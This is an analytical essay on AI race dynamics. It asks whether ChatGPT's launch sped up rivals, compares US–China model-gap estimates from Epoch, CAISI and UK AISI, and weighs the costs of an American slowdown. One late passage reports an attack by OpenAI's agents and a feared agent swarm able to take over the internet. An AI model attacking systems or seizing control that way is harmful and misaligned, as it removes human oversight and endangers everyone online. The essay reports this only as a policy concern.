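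In his testimony about the same period, Altman called 2023 "the beginning of the inflection" and said it had become clear that OpenAI "would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using (Lopatto 2026, reporting live from the trial). He said OpenAI has since raised about $175 billion. Musk's lawsuit gave Altman a reason to say the technology required this fundraising, since the alternative explanation was greed. But the part about users is easy to believe, because every person who used ChatGPT used some of OpenAI's computing power, so its success gave OpenAI a new need for money.

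New competitors also appeared after the launch. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and Altman complained in court of "a lot of efforts to recruit our employees". Moonshot AI started the same month and DeepSeek in July. But founders and investors were already active in AI before the launch. Anthropic was founded in 2021 and raised $580 million in April 2022. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in it, about seven times as much.

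A product's success gives investors an obvious reason to fund similar products, and the size and timing of the increase in investment fit that explanation. No other event of late 2022 explains the increase as well. But we don't know how much of the money would have arrived a year or two later anyway, once GPT-4 was public.

### Did AI become more capable faster?

This is the effect that matters most for safety, and the evidence for it is weakest.

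OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it launched ChatGPT, so GPT-4 can't be a result of ChatGPT's success. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán estimated in May 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, with no obvious jump after ChatGPT.

That doesn't show that the launch had no effect. If a company quadruples its training compute every year, the cost soon exceeds a research budget, even though chips get better. Someone has to pay, and ChatGPT showed investors that customers would. The launch may have kept the trend from slowing, in which case a graph of training compute would show no change even though the launch had an effect.

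Progress in AI capability did eventually speed up. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that meet at a break to the scores of models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. The best score rose by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 points per year after it. The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024, with a 90% interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024.

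Even the start of that interval is more than three months after ChatGPT's launch. The first year after GPT-4 was slow, too, so if the rush of early 2023 made AI more capable, it didn't do so that year. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and the next model to set a record, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.6 in February 2024. That is a gain of less than 1 point, compared with the roughly 8 points expected at the old rate of 8.3 a year.

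Someone who blames ChatGPT can reply that investment takes time to have an effect, since a company has to order chips, build data centres, hire researchers and train a model. Sixteen months from the launch to the break is a plausible time for all that, but almost any break between 2023 and 2025 would also have seemed plausible.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a more specific explanation, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted the performance of later models. Progress had accelerated on three of the measures, and the best fit used one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models.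 The acceleration was in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, which allows models to be trained by trial and error. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, after the interval estimated for the break had ended. The timing could still fit, because the earlier analysis forced its two lines to meet. Under that constraint, a sudden jump in late 2024 would have made the estimated break earlier.

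If reasoning models explain the acceleration, ChatGPT could have caused it only indirectly, by funding the research or by making companies more eager for an advantage. OpenAI was already working on models that reason through mathematics step by step before ChatGPT came out. The money may have brought the method forward by a year, or not at all. We can't tell from the index, because only four of the seventeen record-setting models came out before the launch, and their scores are very uncertain.

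A rival can speed up without the frontier doing so, so Google's progress needs a separate check. PaLM scored 114.6 points in April 2022, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3 in May 2024, which made it the best model on the index at the time. Google therefore gained about 8.3 points a year, the same pace as the frontier before the break. It went from well behind GPT-4 to the front, and the merger of its laboratories may have helped. But two scores with wide uncertainty ranges are not enough to establish that Google moved faster than it would have without ChatGPT.

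### Looking for a control

To measure the launch's effect properly, we would need to know what rival developers would have done without it, which we can't observe. A simple comparison of before and after the launch would also include the effects of everything else that changed, such as GPT-4's release in 2023.

The order of events helps separate the effects of ChatGPT's launch from those of GPT-4's. Google's code red and the announcement of Bard both came before GPT-4's release, so that release can't have caused them. The merger came after both launches, so either or both could have prompted it.

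Another approach is to compare parts of AI that were more and less exposed to ChatGPT. Suppose, to use invented figures, that spending on chatbots tripled in the two years after the launch, while spending on AI for self-driving cars doubled. Then something other than chatbots was probably raising spending on AI in general, and the launch might explain only the further rise of about 50% on top of that doubling. But the comparison would understate ChatGPT's effect if the launch also made investors keener on self-driving cars. It would overstate the effect if investors sold their shares in self-driving companies to buy into chatbots.

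Company plans from before 30 November 2022 would be better evidence than any of this. If Google had scheduled a public chatbot for May 2023, ChatGPT's launch brought Bard forward by about two months, and if it had scheduled one for 2025, by about two years. Musk's lawsuit made many of OpenAI's and Microsoft's emails public, but the jury had to decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so it didn't need to see Google's release plans.

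On 2 December 2025, three years after Google's code red, Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman had declared one at OpenAI. The company released GPT-5.2 nine days later. It must have nearly finished the model when Altman declared the code red, so the alarm could have changed the model's release date but hardly its abilities. This matches 2023, when the quickest and clearest effect was on when companies released what they already had.

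### The paper that angered Altman

In October 2023, while Toner was still on OpenAI's board, she and two colleagues at CSET published their report on costly signals. They contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back with OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT, which they said appeared to have spurred other companies to hurry and cut corners.

Altman reprimanded Toner. In an email that the New York Times later saw, he told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight", he wrote, according to Futurism. Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. Senior people at OpenAI discussed whether she should leave the board, and she has accused Altman of lying to other directors to get her removed.

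The board fired Altman on 17 November, and he was back within days. Many people thought the paper was the cause of his firing. Toner says the press made too much of it and that the directors were already seriously discussing his removal. At the trial she described a pattern of behaviour and said there was "no one single cause" (Fortune (2026)).

In the lines of his email that became public, Altman writes about damage and doesn't deny that ChatGPT set off a rush. We can't count this as an admission, because a chief executive facing a federal investigation would object to a director's public criticism whether it was true or false. The quarrel is better evidence that even a mild claim that ChatGPT's launch sped up the race was unwelcome at OpenAI when it came from inside.

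### Pressure that a company helped to create

OpenAI is now under real pressure from Google. It would be unfair to dismiss that pressure because OpenAI helped cause it, since the company still has to respond to it. OpenAI's staff didn't foresee the effects ChatGPT would have, so the launch isn't evidence that they wanted a race.

OpenAI can't say that its choices make no difference to its rivals. Launching ChatGPT changed when Google released its products and, very probably, how much money went to everyone in the field. OpenAI's own defence of early releases also depends on their having large effects. Altman has long argued that releasing AI gradually gives the public and governments time to adapt, but that can work only if people notice the releases, and rivals notice them too.

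This weakens step 3, though less than critics sometimes assume, because a company that sped up its rivals might not slow them down by stopping. If OpenAI stops, Google won't separate the laboratories it merged or give back its chips, and Amazon has already invested in Anthropic. A company could honestly say, "We shouldn't have started this, but our stopping now wouldn't undo it". It would still have to explain its next launch, because rivals can react to that one too.

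Other developers' releases have also put pressure on rivals. Google's Gemini alarmed OpenAI in 2025, and Claude 3 Opus took the lead on Epoch's index in 2024. A chief executive who cites rivals' speed as a reason to hurry should therefore be able to say how much of it is a reaction to his own company, rather than treating all of it as outside his control.

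## How far behind American models are Chinese models?

When the delay formula is applied to the claim that China won't wait, the lead is the time a Chinese developer would need to match today's best American model. Nobody can measure that until it happens, but researchers can look up when American models first reached the level of today's best Chinese ones. Most of their estimates of this gap for 2025 and 2026 are between four and ten months. David Sacks's "only six to nine months", quoted in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, is within that range. But some of the estimates cover only hacking, and several widely repeated figures aren't in months.

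### Matching a score to a date

Epoch AI measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores on its Capabilities Index. American models have held the top score since 2023. Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

Anyone can do a rough version of the calculation. These are some of Epoch's scores for 2025:

| Model | Country | Released | Score |
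|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (first version) | US | March | 144.03 |
| o3 | US | 16 April | 146.76 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | China | 25 July | 145.26 |
| GPT-5 Pro | US | 7 October | 150.34 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 6 November | 145.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | 18 November | 153.99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | 1 December | 144.60 |

CAISI (2025), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release. The model scored 145.05. The first Gemini 2.5 Pro fell just short of that, so OpenAI's o3 was the first American model to reach it. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 204 days (6.7 months) before Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November.

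But Alibaba's Qwen3 had already scored 145.26 in July, only 100 days after o3. China's best score then hardly moved for months, so the gap grew by a day every day. Both figures are right for their dates, and anyone who wants a small gap can measure it just after a strong Chinese release. (The 100 days are also less than Epoch's minimum of four months, so its own method probably differs a little from this subtraction.)

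The scores are uncertain too. Epoch's range for Kimi K2 Thinking is 142.80 to 146.99. At the top of that range, Kimi would score above o3, so we'd match it to a later American model and the gap would be shorter.

The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward gap from the forward gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The delay formula requires the forward gap. The two are equal if both countries improve at the same steady pace, but they can differ a lot. In July 2025 the backward gap was 100 days. But DeepSeek-V3.2, released 229 days after o3, still didn't match o3's score, and neither did Kimi K2 Thinking. A prediction based on July's figure would have had China catching up with o3 much too early.

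### Points and months

On 6 November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking was 5.3 points behind the best American model. Twelve days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the gap grew to 8.9 points. The time gap grew only from 204 days to 216, because o3 was still the first American model to have reached Kimi's score.

To convert points into months, we can divide by the speed of progress:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

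According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 5.3-point gap equals 4.5 months and the 8.9-point gap equals 7.7 months. Matching dates gave 6.7 and 7.1 months. Converting points to months this way assumes steady progress, but a new model can add months' worth of points in a day.

That may explain why two figures from 2026 seem to disagree. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take nearly seven months. Both figures could still be right if American companies had recently gained 8 points in four months. People who want to alarm Congress about China can therefore cite the four-month gap, while those who want to reassure it can convert the 8 points into a gap of nearly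 seven months.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. According to War on the Rocks, the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's annual report, puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models on the Arena leaderboard at 2.7%, down from 17% in 2023. Arena users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes are converted into ratings like those used in chess.

Suppose the best American model has a rating of 1,500 and the best Chinese one 1,460. The difference is 40 points, or 2.7%, and by the usual chess formula users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. If Arena added 1,000 to every rating, that share would stay the same, but the gap would fall to 1.6%. So a 2.7% gap doesn't mean the Chinese model is 2.7% less capable, and it doesn't show how long catching up would take. Arena's users may also ask questions that both models answer well.

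Two other estimates for June 2026 show how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, the smallest on record, after 10% to 15% for most of the previous year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). On benchmarks run by the research firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5 was about 17% ahead of GLM-5.2, the best Chinese model, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Exame also reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 against 85 for another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, on a test of working in a computer terminal, but 13 against 26 on long programming tasks.

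A gap in test scores disappears once the test becomes too easy for both models. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "every benchmark is a product of a particular era" and warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different years.

### What government testers found

CAISI published its most detailed estimate in May 2026, after testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance that the model solves the task is

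p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

CAISI estimated model capability and task difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On its capability scale, every 200 additional points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

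CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek V4 scored within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on two public benchmarks, one of science questions and one of programming. It was more than 30 points behind on two benchmarks that CAISI describes as uncontaminated, meaning that developers couldn't have trained on the questions.

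Both testers have an interest in the result, since DeepSeek wants users and CAISI belongs to a government competing with China. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. A researcher outside both countries, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found the same pattern. He put Chinese models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times. He thinks Chinese labs may "teach to the test" without meaning to.

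CAISI's estimate is about capability, but a model that is months behind can still win customers if it is cheaper. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models behind American ones on cost as well as capability, but DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the closest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has looked only at cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder reports that the gap was four to five months on 70 narrow tasks and about seven months on simulated networks, where a model has to carry out many steps in a row.

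The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 when it came out that month. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on a benchmark of 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

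The institutes did not estimate how many months Kimi K3 is behind American models, and they called the results preliminary. They rated its overall cyber ability on the Chrome benchmark alone, so the estimate is very uncertain. They also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum ability. The public versions would refuse some of the tasks.

The most recent estimate of the gap in months is Epoch AI's, from October 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. We can't conclude that the cyber gap has widened since July, because Epoch and UK AISI used different tests.

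### Why the estimates may be too high or too low

- Unreleased American models: Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In an article published in December 2026, ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this.
- Hasty Chinese releases: ChinaTalk also cites evidence that Chinese labs rush their models out. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in October and releases it at once. The public dates give a gap of six months, but the real gap is nine.
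- Training to the test: a developer that trains on questions like those in public benchmarks gets scores that flatter its model. On Tveit Ihle's figures, this can hide about four months.
- Open-weight models only: most leading Chinese developers publish their models, but not all of them do so every time. Alibaba released Qwen3-Max only as an online service. If China's best model is closed, a comparison of open-weight models makes China look further behind than it is.
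- Narrow domains: a gap in cyber skills may be larger or smaller than the gap in general. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest in programming by AI agents, while Kimi K3 was far behind at writing attacks on Chrome.

Reporters sometimes leave out these qualifications. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes Barry's cyber result as a "gap in intelligence". It also reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. An 18-point gap is large, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method. To convert the gap into months, we'd need to know when an American model would first have scored 47 on the new version of the index.

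### How far behind would China be on its own?

Chinese developers save time by following American ones closely. ChinaTalk calls this drafting, after cyclists who ride behind a leader to escape the wind. A developer that is a few months behind can buy training data more cheaply, read about methods that already work, or steal secrets. It also learns what is worth attempting. *The Imitation Trap*, from AI Under Heaven, cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

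Distillation is the channel that gets the most attention. Toner (2026) described it to a Senate committee as prompting a model to generate outputs that another developer can use as training data. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that work. A rival that trains on the successful answers can skip much of the trial and error.

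Toner told the senators that Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using over 24,000 accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. These accusations come from a competitor, but distillation is common in China, where Reuters found it in many of the more than 300 papers, patents and other documents it reviewed (The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

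The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has estimated how much distillation matters. On ChinaTalk's account, it reasons as follows:

1. The top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even if we count what the Chinese labs rent abroad.
2. From the way capability has risen with computing power in the past, that advantage should give a lead of about 13 months.
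3. Judging by evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with distillation, Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months.

That leaves a gap of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average of seven. To check the second step, we can treat the lead as the time it takes for a Chinese lab's computing power to grow by the missing factor:

lead in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln G

Here R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, and G is the factor by which effective computing power grows each year. An algorithm that does the same work with half the computation doubles effective computing power. If R is 16, a lead of 13 months requires G to be about 13. That is plausible, because training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about three, which is close to what Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024.

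The answer depends heavily on R, and estimates of R differ. Parrack's ratio of nine to one gives a lead of about ten months. The AI Futures Project supposed a ratio of five to one, which gives a lead of between seven and eight months, but expected China to be only three to six months behind. One reason for the difference is that each country's chips are spread across many companies and uses, while the lead depends on how much computing power the best lab in each country can put into its next model.

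The formula also assumes that algorithms improve as fast in China as in America. If IFP's method does too, and Chinese labs get many of their algorithms from American work, then 13 months understates how far behind China would be without American help. If its algorithms didn't improve and its computing power grew 4.5-fold a year, China would need about 22 months to make up a 16-fold disadvantage. The true figure should be lower, because China's own researchers would surely improve their algorithms. ChinaTalk also suspects that drafting in all its forms is worth more than 6.5 months.

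ChinaTalk's other adjustment makes that harder to believe. If unreleased models add two months to Epoch's seven, China is nine months behind. An advantage in computing power worth 13 months then leaves only four for drafting to explain. For drafting to explain 6.5 months, that advantage would have to be worth about 15.5.

The third step has the least evidence. In one DeepSeek experiment, training on 800,000 examples from the company's best model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But that small model was learning from a much stronger one, and a Chinese lab whose model is already within months of Claude may gain less from copying it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thought copying Claude could at best keep narrowing the gap and would hardly let ByteDance overtake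 it.

Talented researchers, smuggled chips or more efficient methods could also explain why Chinese labs do better than their computing power predicts. If so, IFP's calculation overstates how much of their progress comes from distillation. War on the Rocks warns that it would be complicated to work out how much of China's catching up is due to distillation alone. Epoch AI doubts that borrowed ideas, distillation and talent together could make up for even a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, partly because a lab that learns of a new method still needs months to train a model with it. That doesn't contradict IFP's estimate, which is that labs recover half of the gap, not all of it.

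Other estimates are similar but may not be independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that without distillation the gap could almost double. Khan also worked on Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* (2026), so his figure may rest on the same reasoning as IFP's. Anthropic has argued that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and closing the loopholes in its chip controls, both of which would benefit Anthropic a good deal.

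Better evidence may come soon, because American companies have begun to block distillation. They now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early results suggest that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If the measures keep working and IFP is right, Chinese models should fall further behind in 2027. They might fall behind anyway, since the US government said on 16 November that it would tighten its chip controls again. ChinaTalk points out that anyone who uses Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and the steps it takes, and that a lab can train on those without the reasoning.

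| Measure | Date | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese against American models | Scores to December 2025 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Counts only released models |
| Stanford AI Index, Arena ratings | 2026 | 2.7% | The percentage depends on an arbitrary scale |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About 8 months | One Chinese model |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | May 2026 | 4 months, or 8 points | Leaves out closed Chinese models |
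| Tveit Ihle, public and private tests | Reported June 2026 | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Predates GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 |
| UK AISI, two open-weight models | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Cyber skills only |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | July 2026, updated in August | 32%, against about 76% for leading American models | 41 tasks on one piece of software |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Cyber skills only |
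| Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 47 points, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 | Recent change of method, and no figure in months |
| IFP, gap without distillation | Reported December 2026 | About 13 months | Inferred from computing power, not measured |

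## Does the argument weaken when rivals fall further behind?

Suppose a chief executive says America can't slow down because China is three months behind. If a better measurement puts the gap at two years, she has lost most of her reason to hurry and should be willing to use some of that time for safety. If it puts the gap at one month, she has more reason to hurry. A sound race argument supports less haste the longer the lead is, so someone who concludes "go faster" from every measurement isn't basing that conclusion on the gap.

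The test works only if other things stay equal. When AI becomes more dangerous, a sincere speaker may want to slow down even though the gap hasn't changed.

### Statements and measurements

The table compares what prominent people said about China with an estimate of the gap from about the same time. Trump's 2026 remark comes from *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

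| Date | Speaker | On the gap | What should follow | Estimate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Altman | American leadership is "far from guaranteed" | Tighten security and build more data centres | About two years (Joe Tsai, chairman of Alibaba, April 2024) |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg | Staying years ahead is unrealistic, but a lead of months can compound | Release models openly | The same |
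| January 2025 | Trump | DeepSeek's new model is a "wake-up call" | Compete to win | About 4 months, from OpenAI's o1-preview to DeepSeek's R1 |
| May 2025 | Altman | The lead is "not a huge amount of time" | Don't require government approval before release | About 3 months by July |
| June 2025 | Sacks | "Maybe they're three to six months" behind | Avoid heavy regulation | About 3 months by July |
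| November 2025 | Huang, head of Nvidia | China is "nanoseconds behind" | Race ahead and win developers worldwide | About 7 months |
| November 2025 | Trump | China "will easily catch us" if states regulate AI separately | Adopt one federal standard | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Trump | "We are leading China, and all others" | Don't slow down | 6 to 7 months, on cyber skills only (Epoch AI, October) |

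In 2025 Trump treated China's progress as a reason to compete harder, and in 2026 he treated America's lead as a reason not to slow down. He could be right both times, since a country that is only slightly ahead could lose its lead by slowing down. But he didn't say how large a lead America would need before it could slow down.

Sacks's figures were reasonable. He has also put the gap at six to nine months, which fits later measurements, but he kept opposing a slowdown. Huang's figure was an exaggeration. The day after his remark, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, which was 204 days behind. Nvidia wanted permission to sell more chips in China, and "winning developers worldwide" was an argument for allowing those sales.

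Altman did change his conclusion. In May 2023 he proposed that the government license the most powerful models. Two years later, when estimates of China's lag had fallen from years to months, he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. A sincere user of the race argument would make this change, but OpenAI also had much more money at stake by then. When he supported pacing in September 2026, he gave other reasons. Kumari reports that he worried about people losing control of AI and about one person or company gaining too much power.

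We can't learn much from the table about how these people would react to a very long lead. Since early 2025 the estimates have mostly stayed between three and nine months, and the two-year figure for 2024 was one businessman's guess.

### Three days or seven months

We can also check whether people worry most about what would shrink the lead most. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the AI safety laws under discussion in 2025 would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. If America could train a model ten times as big as China's without those laws, it could train one about 9.8 times as big with them. Selling China advanced chips could reduce America's advantage in computing power to about two to one.

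The previous section's formula converts these ratios into time. If effective computing power grows 13-fold a year, the safety laws would shorten America's lead by about three days, and the chip sales would shorten it by about seven and a half months. Astral Codex Ten points out that Sacks nevertheless opposed safety laws and worked to loosen chip controls. Someone mainly concerned with the lead would be expected to do the reverse.

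Defenders of chip sales say the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from Huawei, China's main chip designer. Astral Codex Ten considers this naive because China would keep developing its own chips anyway. But the defenders are at least making an argument about the American lead, so supporting chip sales doesn't prove that someone is insincere.

Trump kept controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, which Beijing has avoided buying, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. His administration has since said it will tighten the controls.

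Amodei does better on this test because he has consistently asked for tighter controls. He asked for them in January 2025, when he estimated that DeepSeek was seven to ten months behind, and Anthropic asked again in July 2026, when it said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). The controls would also handicap some of Anthropic's competitors, so we can't be sure of the motive.

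### "More than this amount"

Amodei's September 2026 essay makes the clearest attempt to quantify the race argument. He writes that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have" over authoritarian states, above all China. If America slows down by "more than this amount", he writes, "then (unpaced) CCP-associated projects", those tied to the Chinese Communist Party, "will pull ahead". In November he wrote that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (StanislavKrym reproduces the passage). On his figures, America could usually slow down by 6 to 12 months at most.

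In early 2025, he had suggested spending a smaller share of the lead. "Let's say we're two years ahead," he told ChinaTalk, and said America could perhaps spend six months of that, or a quarter, on making its own AI safe. A quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead would be six weeks to three months.

Amodei's own estimates of the gap were about the same in January 2025 and November 2026, but his conclusion changed. In early 2025 he called the objection that China would jump ahead "absolutely correct", and by September 2026 he wanted to slow down. In the September essay, he attributes the change to greater danger. After the attack by OpenAI's agents, he feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That is a good reason to change his mind, but we haven't yet seen him respond to a change in the gap.

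The essay also says democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which is hard to do while also spending that lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. Nobody had a clear answer, though they wanted America to get further ahead so that it could be comfortable with pacing.

Amodei can reply that there are two ways to get ahead. He told ChinaTalk that America can accelerate, which leaves less time to be careful, or hold China back with export controls, which leaves more. America could then use the controls to build a lead and use the extra time to work on safety. But anyone who plans to do this has to say how large a lead is enough to start. Otherwise they can reach a 12-month lead and decide to wait until it is 18 months, then 24.

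Qian thinks people stay anxious about China despite reassuring measurements because they turn to its other advantages, such as electricity and talent. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but it can't turn the extra power into computing without enough advanced chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

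Moving from one advantage to the next fits Kunda's account of motivated reasoning. Qian attributes this to fear of losing, so people with no money at stake can do it too. It may sometimes be sensible, because benchmarks don't measure everything that could help China later.

### What would a slowdown cost?

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese projects are "unpaced", meaning that they would continue at full speed while America slowed down. But Chinese developers advance partly by following American ones, so an American slowdown should delay them too. If P is the length of the American delay in months and k is the share of it that carries over to China, then

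lead afterwards = lead before − (1 − k) × P

When the leader delays, Chinese laboratories may also slow down, by k months for each month of delay. If k is zero, a seven-month delay uses up a seven-month lead, and if k is one half, it takes a 14-month delay. Nobody has measured k, and it would probably fall during a long slowdown as Chinese laboratories relied more on their own research.

ChinaTalk's December 2026 article on an American slowdown considers two ways to slow down. In the first, the government limits the computing power companies use for development, or their use of AI to automate AI research. The article concludes that America would lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so a large cut in computing power delays development by fewer months than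 we might expect.

By the same formula, halving America's computing power would shorten its lead by about three months, so a seven-month lead would shrink to about four. If the lead is only three to six months, as the AI Futures Project expected, the same cut could almost eliminate it.

In the second scenario, companies keep developing models but test them for longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would get new models to learn from six months later. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the real gap and might widen it. But the gap could appear to close, since most measurements use release dates. People who rely on those measurements might then demand an end to the delays. Holding models back also doesn't slow the growth of capability, so it does little to prevent an accident inside a laboratory.

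Both findings depend on how much Chinese developers still learn from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to block distillation, although ChinaTalk reports that a grey market in China resells access to Claude. If the companies succeed, America's lead should grow, but an American slowdown will also delay China less. People who support both blocking distillation and slowing down can't assume that they will get the full benefit of each.

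### What would the time buy?

Amodei's November essay proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's projections for the waiting period and for two smaller steps that Anthropic is taking itself.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
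|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, if kept up | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The third measure is Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining (the first stage of training) for its next model. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. If they are roughly right, America could take all three measures without losing a lead of 6 to 12 months.

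America's lead may not give it enough time to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could make AI much safer, but that is longer than the lead he thinks America usually has. By his own limit, America could take that long only if its slowdown also delayed China, it widened its lead first, or China agreed to slow down too. He hopes for some of each, and his plan includes export controls and talks with China. Lifland expects safety to take many years, so for him a deal with China is probably necessary.

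Others think America shouldn't give up any of its lead. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sides with Trump. Parrack, who thinks America can afford to pace, considers the objection that it might lose its lead by accident. That could easily happen if it planned to use every month of its estimated lead, because Epoch's measurements of the gap range from four months to 14. An American government that believed it was seven months ahead, and slowed down by seven, might find that it had been only four months ahead.

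Even then, China might only draw level. Thezvi thinks America has more room than Amodei allows, especially because China could only get far ahead by pushing the frontier forward itself, with much less computing power than America. A short period of equality might be tolerable if AI kept improving at its present speed. People who expect AI to start improving itself much faster have more reason to worry.

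### When a short lead may be decisive

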